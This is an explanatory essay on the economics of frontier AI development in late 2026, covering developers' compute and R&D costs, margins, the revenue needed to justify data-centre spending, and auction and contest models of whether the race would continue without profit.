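# Whether frontier AI development would continue if it stayed unprofitable

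## The question and the money behind frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general AI models at a given time. In early December 2026, the companies that build and run them are spending at a record pace, with capital spending on AI approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. Epoch AI (2026) calculated that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August. Investors are nevertheless worried. The Nasdaq share index had its worst November since the financial crisis of 2008, and shares in Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, fell 25.5% that month, according to CzechCrunch's *Z premianta otloukánek, OpenAI zaostává*.

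The spending rests on two expectations: that more computing power will make better models, and that better models will earn the money back. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers as betting on the first. People disagree about what would happen to AI progress if the second proved wrong. Some think progress would slow as spending fell. Others think rivalry between companies and between states would keep the spending going at a loss. A third group thinks the fate of the leading companies would hardly matter, because progress would continue with chips already sold and open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify). They disagree partly about facts and partly about what "progress" and "unprofitable" mean, and some accounting is needed to separate the two kinds of disagreement.

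### What a frontier developer pays for

A developer's largest bill is for compute, meaning computing work or the chips that supply it. Part of this is R&D compute: experiments, and the training runs that produce a model before anyone uses it. Most of the rest is inference, which is running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Then come staff, and smaller items such as marketing. Epoch AI split the expenses of Anthropic and of two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its dollar figures give these shares:

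| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| R&D compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with "other" | 15% | 23% |
| Other | | 27% | 15% |

The Chinese figures come from listing documents. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on press reports of the company's late-2025 projections, which seem to have been a little low. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's prospectus gives 2025 compute costs of $7.3 billion, whereas Epoch's two compute lines total $6.8 billion.

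Spending has since shifted further towards research. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, at most 27% of it went on serving customers and at least 66% on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That split is an estimate because Anthropic runs its chips as one shared pool. The share for serving may also be low because the company had too few chips to meet demand. The bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone and is growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

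Only a small share of research money pays for the training runs that produce released models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, including about $500 million on final training runs. The rest paid for smaller-scale experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For MiniMax and Z.ai, they took R&D spending from the companies' listing documents and estimated the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it needed, a realistic chip speed and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. By these estimates, final runs accounted for 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai.

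If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a competitor who can learn that from the leader should be able to copy the result for much less. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this by checking whether followers spend a larger share on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but Z.ai doesn't, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12% if one model family is excluded. They call the evidence inconclusive, and three companies are too few to support much more than that.

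Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive training run in Epoch's database at each date, in 2023 dollars. The record was under a million dollars a decade ago and in the hundreds of millions by July 2026. The latest figure is roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so the record has about doubled every year since then. These are outside estimates with wide error, and they count only hardware wear and electricity during the run. Epoch AI also counted research staff in an earlier study, and attributed 47–67% of the development cost to hardware, 29–49% to staff and 2–6% to energy. It projected that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend held. If the record was $500 million in mid-2026, another year of doubling would bring it to $1 billion in mid-2027, in line with that projection.

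### Where a dollar goes

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute against revenue of $16.29 billion, or about 55 cents for each dollar of revenue. Partner fees and marketing took around 19 cents, according to Tom's Hardware's figures, and part of that went to cloud companies for reselling Claude. Staff and other costs were slightly more than the remainder, which left the company with a small loss.

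The 55 cents go mostly to hyperscalers (very large cloud companies with data centres worldwide, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet) and to neoclouds, younger companies that rent out AI chips usually bought with borrowed money. These companies have mostly spent the money already, as capital expenditure on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power supply. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. The total is about $8.5 billion a year when the up-front cost is spread over the life of the equipment and the return that investors require is added.

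Servers make up 60% of that, and the money for them goes to Nvidia and other chip makers, and through them to the makers of memory, which accounts for 63% of the cost of a chip's components. Electricity costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the total, on Epoch's assumptions that the machines draw 71% of their full load, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and power costs 8.34 cents a kilowatt-hour. So if the cloud company charged Anthropic only what the data centre cost it, about 33 cents of the customer's dollar would go to the makers of servers and chips, and 4 cents to the power supplier. Both figures are rough, because Epoch modelled only Nvidia machines, while Anthropic also rents chips designed by Google and Amazon, and any extra profit for the cloud company would shrink both shares.

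Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, compete with it and resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Some of the money they invest therefore comes back to them as cloud revenue. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion in 2025, and close to half of that went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which draws on accounts that a journalist obtained and the *Financial Times* verified.

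Much of the money in the chain has been promised but not yet paid. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Suppliers rely on such contracts to build in advance, so disappointing sales at one developer can frighten the shareholders of companies two or three links away. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* traces this effect from OpenAI to Oracle, which rents it computing power, and to Nvidia, but rightly cautions that one developer's missed target doesn't show that anyone has ordered fewer chips.

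### Earning on every request and losing money overall

Suppose a company answers a trillion requests a year, charging one cent and spending 0.4 cents on inference for each. The first column below shows its accounts in billions of dollars, and the other two columns each change one thing.

| | This year | Twice the requests | No R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Inference | 4 | 8 | 4 |
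| Left after inference | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| R&D compute | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Staff | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sales and other | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Operating result | −3 | +3 | +3 |

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, here 60%. Operating margin is the share left after all running costs, including research and staff, here −30%. The company makes a gross profit of 0.6 cents on each request but loses $3 billion overall, all of it from work on models it hasn't yet sold. It could become profitable by growing, or immediately by stopping research and selling its current model until customers left for a rival's better one.

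Anthropic was in roughly this position in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimated that it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving its models, but it still made an operating loss, mainly because of research spending.

Companies also publish "adjusted" margins, which leave out some costs. If the invented company paid $1 billion of its staff bill in shares, it could report an adjusted operating margin of −20%. Adjustments can even turn a loss into a profit. For the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted margin of 15% and an actual one of −3%, because the adjusted figure excludes pay in shares and about $2 billion of charitable charges, as Sacra notes. A net loss also includes changes in the value of a company's own securities, which use no cash. Of Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half, $72.4 billion arose because notes that investors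 can swap for its shares had risen in value, according to Hindustan Times.

A run rate is recent revenue scaled up to a year. If the invented company took in $1.2 billion in December, it could announce a run rate of $14.4 billion at the end of a year in which it booked $10 billion. That pace may not last, because customers who pay by use can use less in January. According to Realtid's *OpenAI:s nya siffror gör marknaden nervös*, OpenAI's figure of about $50 billion for the end of November adds subscriptions to an estimate of what other customers would spend in a year at their recent rate of use.

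Capex also distorts reported profits, because accountants spread it over time. Suppose the invented company buys $5 billion of chips and expects them to last five years. It pays all the cash upfront but records a cost of only $1 billion a year. During a building boom, profits therefore look better than cash flow, and the charges continue after the building stops.

### What "poor returns" and "keep going" can mean

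The mildest case that people call poor returns is a loss during growth, as in the first column of the invented accounts. A company can make such a loss without any shortage of customers. Anthropic made its third-quarter loss while, in its own words, "customer demand exceeds available compute" (The Tribune, *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*, 2026).

A business can also make money and still return less than its cost of capital, which is what its investors could expect to earn elsewhere at a similar risk. If the one-gigawatt data centre brought in $6 billion a year, it would cover its running costs more than six times over, so the owner would keep it switched on. But it would fall short of the $8.5 billion needed to justify the investment, so the owner wouldn't build another. Nobody knows for certain in advance whether a project will earn enough, because that depends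 on how long the chips stay useful. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at about $13 billion if they last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. An income of $10 billion a year would therefore justify the investment if the chips last seven years, but not if they last three.

Another possibility is closed financing, in which shareholders and lenders refuse to provide new money whatever the company's prospects. The largest developers are exposed to this because they plan data centres that cost far more than their profits and possibly more than they can raise, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In August, before share prices fell in the autumn, the paper concluded from Anthropic's case that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute.

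Falling demand is the worst of these conditions for a developer. If the hypothetical company lost half its requests, its loss would double to $6 billion. If its contracts also required it to pay for the idle inference chips, as many of Anthropic's do, the loss would be $8 billion. OpenAI's revenue stalled this autumn, about 20% below an internal target according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, but so far it has not fallen.

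"Keep going" is just as loose. It can mean that the frontier advances, so that someone builds a model more capable than any before it. It can mean that others catch up, reproducing at lower cost what the leaders have already done. Or it can mean only that people go on using the models that exist. The first takes billions of dollars a year in R&D compute, the second plausibly a fraction of that, and the third no research at all. Going by costs alone, and leaving aside what governments or determined rivals might do, the answers come out roughly like this:

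| | The frontier advances | Others catch up | Existing models stay in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses during growth | Yes, while investors cover the gap | Yes | Yes |
| Returns below the cost of capital | More slowly, as fewer new chips arrive | Yes, on chips already built | Yes, while income covers running costs |
| Closed financing | Only where a company has profits to spend | Yes, for those who can still pay for chips | Yes, where each request earns money |
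| Falling demand | Least likely, since customers' money shrinks too | Perhaps more easily, if idle chips rent cheaply | Less than before |

The answers differ most clearly when investors stop providing money. The invented company could then break even by halving its spending on R&D compute from $6 billion to $3 billion. Its customers would notice nothing at first, but its next model would come later or be weaker. A rival inside a profitable cloud company would carry on as before, and a small developer with a few thousand rented chips would keep copying the previous year's best models. People who predict that AI progress will stall when investors leave are usually thinking of companies like the first, while those who predict that cheap chips and open models will sustain it are usually thinking of developers like the third, so the two predictions can be compatible.

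## The case that progress slows when investors stop paying

Some people expect AI progress to slow if investors withdraw, because it has so far depended on spending that grows every year. *AI stocks could crash* (Todd, 2024) considers what a fall in AI shares would do. A reader's comment under the essay argues that AI has improved because compute and algorithms have both improved exponentially, and that this depended on exponential growth in investment and in the number of people joining the field. "A bubble burst would break the investment exponential", the commenter writes, and probably the growth in researchers as well. Compute and algorithms would then improve more slowly, and so would AI.

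Progress would slow even if spending only stopped growing. Bengio and colleagues say that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, a pace that would make the runs of 2030 roughly 3,000 times as large as those of 2025. Better chips can supply only part of that growth. If a dollar bought 40% more computing each year, a developer with a fixed budget would need almost five years to get the fivefold increase that the leaders have been getting every year.

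Bengio and colleagues make the same link when they discuss what might hold AI back before 2030. Many companies struggle to put AI to use, so the returns on data centres are uncertain, and developers may sharply reduce their spending if the revenue doesn't come. They call this a "potential ceiling on capability progress". Weaker investment also appears in two of the four scenarios for 2030 they present with the OECD. In one, progress stalls completely, and a large drop in investment is one possible cause. In the other, which is milder, lower returns make investors more cautious, and the AI systems of 2030 are useful assistants but can't do a month's professional work alone.

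Better algorithms could partly make up for having less compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic improvements reduce the compute needed for a given result by a factor of two to six each year. But researchers find these improvements by running experiments, which already take up most of OpenAI's R&D compute. A developer short of money would therefore find fewer improvements, as well as training smaller models.

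Growth in compute might slow even without a crash. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors who are unsure of their returns will pay for one expansion and wait to see what it earns before paying for the next. Larger projects also take longer to build, so the wait grows with each expansion. According to an answer on the forum thread *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains*, each leading company would need a five-gigawatt system for training alone in 2028 to stay on trend. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion a gigawatt, each system would cost $190 billion.

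### Who expects a crash

None of these writers claims a crash is coming. Todd thought in 2024 that there was a good chance of one, but he kept about half of his share investments in AI companies because he believed the market was underrating the technology. He guessed that a 50% fall in AI shares might add a couple of years to his estimate of when AI would transform the economy. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, also thinks a crash is possible, though unlikely, but he sees it as a result of slower progress rather than a cause. He told Milmo, in *‘We could hit a wall’*, that research could run into an unforeseen difficulty and that "a real [financial] crash" could follow, since investors are counting on steady advances.

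Others expect the funding to run out. Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the industry, argued in his newsletter Where's Your Ed At in 2025 that no company selling generative AI had a path to profit without enormous price rises. By his figures, OpenAI's spending on inference in 2024 equalled half its revenue, and its spending on training equalled another three quarters. Newer models also work through long chains of reasoning before they answer, which makes each request more expensive. The economist Storm, in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, regards the data-centre boom as a bubble that will be expensive when it bursts.

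Anthropic's 2026 accounts suggest that serving customers is profitable, contrary to what Zitron thought, although the company's overall losses mean his wider doubt remains. The commenter's argument doesn't depend on Zitron's forecast, since someone who thinks a crash is improbable can still agree that it would slow AI down.

### What the spending has to earn

How likely investors are to stop paying depends on how much the spending has to bring in. Five technology companies will spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure this year, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*. Take $800 billion as a round figure, and suppose that all of it goes on AI, that the equipment lasts five years and that investors want a 10% annual return. A dollar received next year is then worth 1/1.1 of a dollar today, a dollar received the year after is worth 1/1.1²,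 and so on. The required yearly income, C, in billions of dollars, is therefore the one that satisfies

C/1.1 + C/1.1² + C/1.1³ + C/1.1⁴ + C/1.1⁵ = 800.

The five fractions add up to 3.79 times C, so C is about $211 billion. This is cash left over after electricity, staff and other running costs. If those costs take half of what customers pay, which is a margin of 50%, customers have to pay about $422 billion a year. Other assumptions give quite different answers, shown here in billions of dollars a year:

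| Equipment lasts | Cash needed | Revenue at a 30% margin | Revenue at a 50% margin | Revenue at a 70% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 322 | 1,072 | 643 | 460 |
| 5 years | 211 | 703 | 422 | 301 |
| 7 years | 164 | 548 | 329 | 235 |

The test is somewhat harsh because it assumes that buildings wear out as quickly as chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion and has to earn about $7.6 billion a year after running costs. At that ratio, $800 billion of spending would need to earn only $160 billion a year.

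On the other hand, $422 billion of revenue covers only one year's purchases. If the companies spent $800 billion every year, by the fifth year they would have five batches of equipment in use and need $2.1 trillion of revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualized revenue of $105 billion in August. That leaves out other AI earnings, such as what Google and Meta make by using their chips to improve search and sell advertising, but it is far short of $2.1 trillion.

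Published versions of this calculation appear to conflict, mainly because they cover different amounts of equipment over different periods. *When it all comes crashing down*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that the consultancy Bain estimated the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to support $500 billion a year of building, and expected it to fall $800 billion short. If equipment lasts five years and must earn a 10% return, building at that rate requires about $660 billion of cash a year once five years' worth of equipment is in use. Bain's revenue figure therefore implies a margin of about 33%.

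*How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026) reports J.P. Morgan's estimate of the revenue needed for a return on all the AI investment it expects through 2030: $650 billion a year, or $35 a month from every iPhone user. The estimate is low because it assumes that the revenue continues "into perpetuity", as the bank's report puts it in a passage quoted in 3DTested's *USD650 billion in annual revenue required to deliver 10 percent return*. Aliaga mentions estimates that the whole build-out could exceed $5 trillion. A 10% return on $5 trillion would take $500 billion a year if the revenue continued forever, but $1.3 trillion a year if the equipment lasted five years. J.P. Morgan's figure is therefore a minimum, and a low one if the owners have to keep replacing chips.

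Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* reports that David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, put the need at $600 billion a year. Milmo reports that Cahn has since concluded that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments planned for the coming decade. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. The technology analyst Benedict Evans disagrees. He told Milmo that the oil and gas industry spends $600 billion a year on extraction, and that AI could justify its cost by changing advertising, search and software without becoming anything like AGI.

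An owner who misses the target may keep the existing machines running but won't order the next, larger batch. If progress depends on growth in computing power, that is enough to slow it.

### How a fall can feed on itself

A crash in share prices slows AI only if it makes new funding scarcer or more expensive. The chips already in use keep running when prices fall. Nvidia's shares fell 60% in 2022, according to Todd, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

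Borrowing has become more expensive for weaker companies this autumn. The yield on bonds of CoreWeave, a neocloud, rose to almost 18% in late November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026), and new lenders would presumably want a similar return. If a company borrows $10 billion for chips and repays it over five years, the chips have to earn $2.6 billion a year at 10% interest and $3.2 billion at 18%. Some projects that are worthwhile at the lower rate aren't at the higher one. Insuring Alphabet's debt against default, by contrast, cost about 0.84% a year at the end of October, according to Singh's *Is the AI investment boom losing steam?*. That price has since reached a record, according to Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*, but investors still treat Alphabet as a much safer borrower than CoreWeave.

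Developers that depend on selling new shares are exposed too. Business Standard attributes much of the stall in OpenAI's revenue to the slow start of its latest model, GPT-6.2, and reports that the company now wants to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had earlier hoped for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion, so the amount sought has fallen by at least a third and the valuation by about 11%. A developer can fall behind quickly if a weaker model brings in less revenue and so leaves less money for the next one.

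When a developer cuts its compute spending, its suppliers lose revenue, and some of those suppliers are also its investors. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI and received $10 billion in revenue from it in the September quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's sales, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026). Nvidia sells OpenAI chips and has agreed to invest in it. If suppliers put 20 cents of every dollar they earn from a developer back into its shares, and other investors withdraw $2 billion, the developer buys $2 billion less computing. Its suppliers then invest $400 million less, so it cuts another $400 million and loses a further $80 million of investment, and so on until the total cut reaches $2.5 billion. If suppliers reinvested 50 cents, the total would be $4 billion. The same reinvestment also amplifies growth in compute spending when other investors put more money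 in.

Shareholders may reward a company for cutting AI spending. On 14 September, Nvidia's shares fell more than 3% while Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose. In *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, Roytburg (2026) interprets this as investors separating the companies that need endless AI spending from those that could profit by reducing it. The hyperscalers' shares have since fallen along with the rest, but the pressure on them to spend less has grown. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, 52% expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase capital spending, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026).

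So far, spending has not slowed. PYMNTS calculated that five large companies spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest reported quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier. None of the 180 senior technology executives it surveyed at large American companies planned to cut their AI budgets, although the survey ran between May and July, before share prices fell. Analysts at Moody's, the credit-rating agency, warn that higher funding costs could eventually restrain spending, but they still expect it to exceed $1 trillion in 2027, according to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

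In his reply to the comment under his essay, Todd says past investment has already "baked in" a lot of growth in compute. If companies cut their spending today, the effects might not appear for a couple of years. New advances could bring investors back before then, so a fall might never become a spiral. The Swiss bank UBS gives a similar timescale for a different threat. It estimates that pauses in construction could endanger about 30% of the American data-centre capacity due in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

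The commenter found Todd's point persuasive and now thinks it less likely that falling investment and weaker capabilities would reinforce each other. Todd accepts the simpler claim that a long drop in investment would slow AI. He used to think that shares could crash without much effect on investment, because the hyperscalers have steady income from other businesses. He admits that this argument is now weaker, because they spend far more relative to that income and borrow a much larger share of what they spend.

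### Why the internet's survival is a poor guide

An obvious objection is that internet use kept growing every year after the dot-com crash of 2000, even though share prices collapsed and many companies failed.

The commenter answers that some technologies depend more on investment than others. Apple held more than $250 billion of cash in 2017 and had no good way to invest it, so a shortage of capital probably wouldn't have hurt the iPhone much. Internet use could spread over cables that earlier investors had paid for. A frontier developer depends more on new investment, because it has improved its models by using several times more compute each year, and its existing data centres can't supply the next increase.

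Newcomers bought optical fibre cheaply after the dot-com crash and could use it for decades, but AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. It cites Mihir Kshirsagar, a technology policy specialist at Princeton University, who doubts that a glut of three-year-old chips would let newcomers challenge companies that can afford the latest ones.

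This answer applies only to frontier development, since existing models could spread through the economy after a crash much as the internet did. The forum post *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* also notes that Google and Microsoft can pay for AI out of hugely profitable businesses, for as long as their shareholders believe in it. This is a difference from 2000, and it supports the case that progress would continue. But that income would fall short of planned spending in 2027, when J.P. Morgan expected in June that the hyperscalers' operations would generate more than $900 billion of cash and their capital spending would exceed $1.1 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). On those figures, they could still spend more than they are spending this year without any outside investors, but they would have to give up most of the expected growth in spending.

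## The case that the race continues without profit

People who expect the spending to continue argue that a company may keep buying chips even if they earn a poor return. If it stopped, a rival with a better model might take its customers, which could cost it more than a few years of losses.

### What executives have said

During Alphabet's *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024) on 23 July, an analyst asked Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, whether the industry was about to build too much. Pichai answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". He said surplus infrastructure would last a long time and Alphabet could use it across its other businesses.

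That argument applies better to Alphabet than to a company that only makes models. Even for Alphabet it has a weak point, because servers were the largest part of its capital spending and AI chips soon lose their value. Alphabet also has more to lose now. Its capital spending was $13.2 billion in that quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and it plans to spend up to $205 billion in 2026, about four times that quarter's annualized rate.

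Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was blunter in a podcast interview on 18 September, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence* (2025). He thought it "quite possible" that AI was a bubble, as Molla reported in *Zuckerberg*, and said it would be very unfortunate to misspend a couple of hundred billion dollars. But he saw more risk in building too slowly and missing superintelligence (AI that outperforms people), according to Fortune (2025). The loss he was willing to contemplate was large but limited, since $200 billion is less than a year and a half of Meta's capital spending at this year's rate.

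Neither man had retreated by October 2026, though both had changed their reasons. In Kantrowitz's interview *Sundar Pichai*, Google's chief executive said that his cloud business was "forgoing short-term revenues" to leave enough compute for frontier research. He argued that a frontier developer sees new capabilities earlier and can use its best model to help build the next one. According to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he also said that today's compute reflects decisions he made in 2024, and that everyone now wishes they had planned for twice as much. Pichai (2026) told investors in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82% in a year by the second quarter.

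Zuckerberg said on 21 October that "our investments are paying off", and Meta raised the low end of its planned 2026 capital spending from $130 billion to $135 billion, according to The Business Times' *Meta boosts bet on AI with spending outlook, new stock class* (2026). Both men, who once said some waste would be tolerable, now suggest there is little.

They said this before the worst of the autumn's fall in share prices, and executives who need patient investors have reason to sound confident. Google's choice to keep chips from paying cloud customers is better evidence, because it costs the company revenue. Conversations at Meta were less relaxed in private than in public. On the Cheeky Pint podcast (2026, *Muse Wonder*), Zuckerberg recalled that late last year Meta decided to spend $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen the models, though Witman (2026) notes in *A 44-minute call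 and a memo* that the figure was off the cuff. Meta went ahead even though, Witman reports, its finance chief, Susan Li, repeatedly took its head of AI, Alexandr Wang, aside to warn him that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms".

### Why a company might accept a loss

One reason is the size of the prize. A developer that believes it has a 5% chance of building a business worth $10 trillion should be willing to pay up to $500 billion for that chance, even though it will probably lose the money.

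Fear of displacement is another reason to keep spending without profit. Meta spent years reaching its users on Apple's terms, and *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms* (Wallace, 2026) presents its AI spending as an attempt to own everything itself. Meta wants its Muse agents to shop on people's behalf, which could disrupt the advertising business that pays for them. But if someone's agents are going to disrupt that business anyway, Meta is better off owning the agents, even if they earn less than the advertisements did.

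Long construction times make this fear harder to manage. A company that waits to see what its last expansion earns, while its rivals keep building, may be short of chips for years. Ruth Porat, Alphabet's president, said of investment that "by the time you need it, it's too late" (Lake, 2026, *Alphabet President Ruth Porat on how Google is funding AI*).

Some people who run AI companies also want things other than profit. In August, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reported Zuckerberg's view of the technology's dangers. Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI has a reason to keep his own company at the frontier even if it makes no profit. Meta plans to issue non-voting shares, which it can use to raise money, pay staff and buy companies while Zuckerberg stays in control. Shareholders who dislike his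 spending can sell their shares but will find it hard to stop him.

According to the podcast This Week in Startups, the same essay lists the United States falling behind China as a risk. National rivalry can make executives and officials reluctant to slow down, but it helps a company's finances only if a government provides money through contracts, loans or subsidies.

### Bidding for a dollar

In 1971, the economist Martin Shubik used a party game to describe how rivalry can lead people to overspend. An auctioneer sells a dollar bill to the highest bidder, in steps of five cents, but the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid and gets nothing. Suppose Ann has bid 95 cents and Bob 90. If Bob stops, he loses 90 cents. If he bids a dollar and wins, he breaks even. But once he bids a dollar, Ann loses 95 cents if she stops, and only 5 cents if she bids $1.05 and wins.

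By this point both bidders are sure to lose money overall. But each new bid adds only 10 cents to what the bidder already owes and might win a dollar, so it is worth making whenever the other bidder is more than 10% likely to stop, however high the bidding has gone. Shubik reported that the two bidders often paid three to five dollars between them.

Bidders get trapped because neither knows when the other will run out of money. Barry O'Neill, a political scientist, worked out in 1986 what happens when they do know. If each has exactly $2.50, someone who has already bid $1.55 can go to the limit for another 95 cents, which is less than the dollar at stake. A rival with a lower bid would have to add at least a dollar to match that and would gain nothing, so a bid of $1.55 wins. By the same reasoning, a bid of 60 cents also wins, so the first bidder opens at 60 cents and the other stays out.

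AI developers can't work backwards like this, since nobody knows how much more a rival will be able to raise. Losing is also worse in the game than in the AI race, because a developer that loses still has its chips and some customers, whereas Bob has nothing.

### Contests in which everyone pays

In an all-pay auction, each bidder makes one sealed bid, the highest bid wins, and everyone pays what they bid. If two identical companies compete for a prize worth 200, neither can settle on a fixed bid, because a rival who predicted it would bid slightly more. In the stable outcome, each picks its bid at random, with every amount from 0 to 200 equally likely. A bid of 120 then beats the rival 60% of the time, so it wins 120 on average and costs 120. Any other bid in the range also breaks even on average.

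Each company therefore spends 100 on average, the two together spend 200, and the average profit is zero. With more identical bidders, each spends less, but their expected total spending still equals the value of the prize.

These are averages, and in half of all such contests the two companies together spend more than the prize is worth, even though neither has made a mistake. According to Shontell (2026), in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning*, the investment bank Jefferies thinks the most likely outcome of the AI boom is a massive destruction of American capital. That could happen even if every company had judged its chances correctly.

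Rivals spend less when winning is worth more to one than to the other. If it is worth 200 to one company and 100 to the other, the weaker one often bids nothing and the stronger one never needs to bid more than 100. Their expected combined spending falls to 75, and the stronger company makes an average profit of 100.

The largest budget doesn't always produce the best AI model, so a contest that the economist Gordon Tullock proposed in 1980 may be more realistic. In its simplest form, a company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending:

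p₁ = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)

Here x₁ is the company's own spending, the other x's are its rivals' and n is the number of companies. (The general version raises each x to a power, which is larger where small differences in spending matter more.) If the prize is worth V, the company's expected profit is V × p₁ − x₁, and it keeps adding to its budget until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When all the companies are identical, each stops at V(n − 1)/n², and together they spend V(n − 1)/n. For a prize of 200, this gives:

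| Companies | Each spends | All spend | Average profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 44 | 133 | 22 |
| 5 | 32 | 160 | 8 |
| 10 | 18 | 180 | 2 |

More rivals push total spending towards the value of the prize, while each company spends less. If two of five developers failed in a crash, total spending would fall from 160 to 133, but each survivor would raise its own budget from 32 to 44. If frontier progress depends on the largest single budget, a few bankruptcies might not slow it, provided that at least two rivals remain, because a lone survivor would have no need to outspend anyone.

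Companies would earn more if they all spent less, but each has a reason not to. Two companies that agreed to spend 25 each, rather than 50, would each make a profit of 75. One of them could then raise its profit to about 84 by spending 46, which would cut the other's profit to about 46. Forlini (2026), in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier*, argues similarly that calls for a joint slowdown fail if one developer, such as Meta, won't take part.

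### When the next step is worth taking

Real developers can reconsider as they go. Suppose one has spent 100 on models that failed to win the market, and another 50 would buy a 40% chance of a prize worth 200. That chance is worth 0.4 × 200 = 80, which is more than 50, so the developer continues. It will have spent 150 in total and will lose 70 on average. But if it stopped, it would lose 100, because the first 100 is gone either way.

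If the attempt fails and the developer gets the same offer again, the answer is the same. A developer that kept accepting would have about a 22% chance of failing three times in a row, by which point it would have spent 250 and gained nothing.

A newcomer with the same odds would also pay the 50, so the 100 already spent is not itself a reason to go on. Managers who want to justify an earlier decision might make the common mistake of continuing even if the chance of winning fell to 20% and was worth only 40, less than the 50 still to be paid.

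Money that a company has promised but not yet paid is different, because it reduces the added cost of continuing. If the developer must pay a cloud company 30 of the 50 whether or not it continues, continuing adds only 20 to its costs and is worthwhile at any chance above 10%. Anthropic's long-term compute contracts could have this effect, except where the company can renegotiate them or rent the capacity to someone else.

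With a 40% chance of winning 200, the developer stops once the next step costs more than 80. One more annual doubling in the cost of training runs would exceed that limit, raising the cost of the step from 50 to 100. Even at a cost of 50, the developer stops if the prize falls below 125, perhaps because rivals cut their prices.

A developer's existing debt can deter new lenders and end its part in the race, even when the next step is worth taking. Suppose the developer borrowed its first 100 and must repay those lenders before anyone else. It now needs another 50 for a 40% chance of winning 200. If it wins, only 100 is left for the new lender. A 40% chance of 100 is worth 40, less than the 50 lent, so a sensible new lender refuses. The original lenders might still provide the 50, because otherwise they get nothing back. Suppliers and shareholders with money already in a developer may likewise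 support it after outsiders have stopped.

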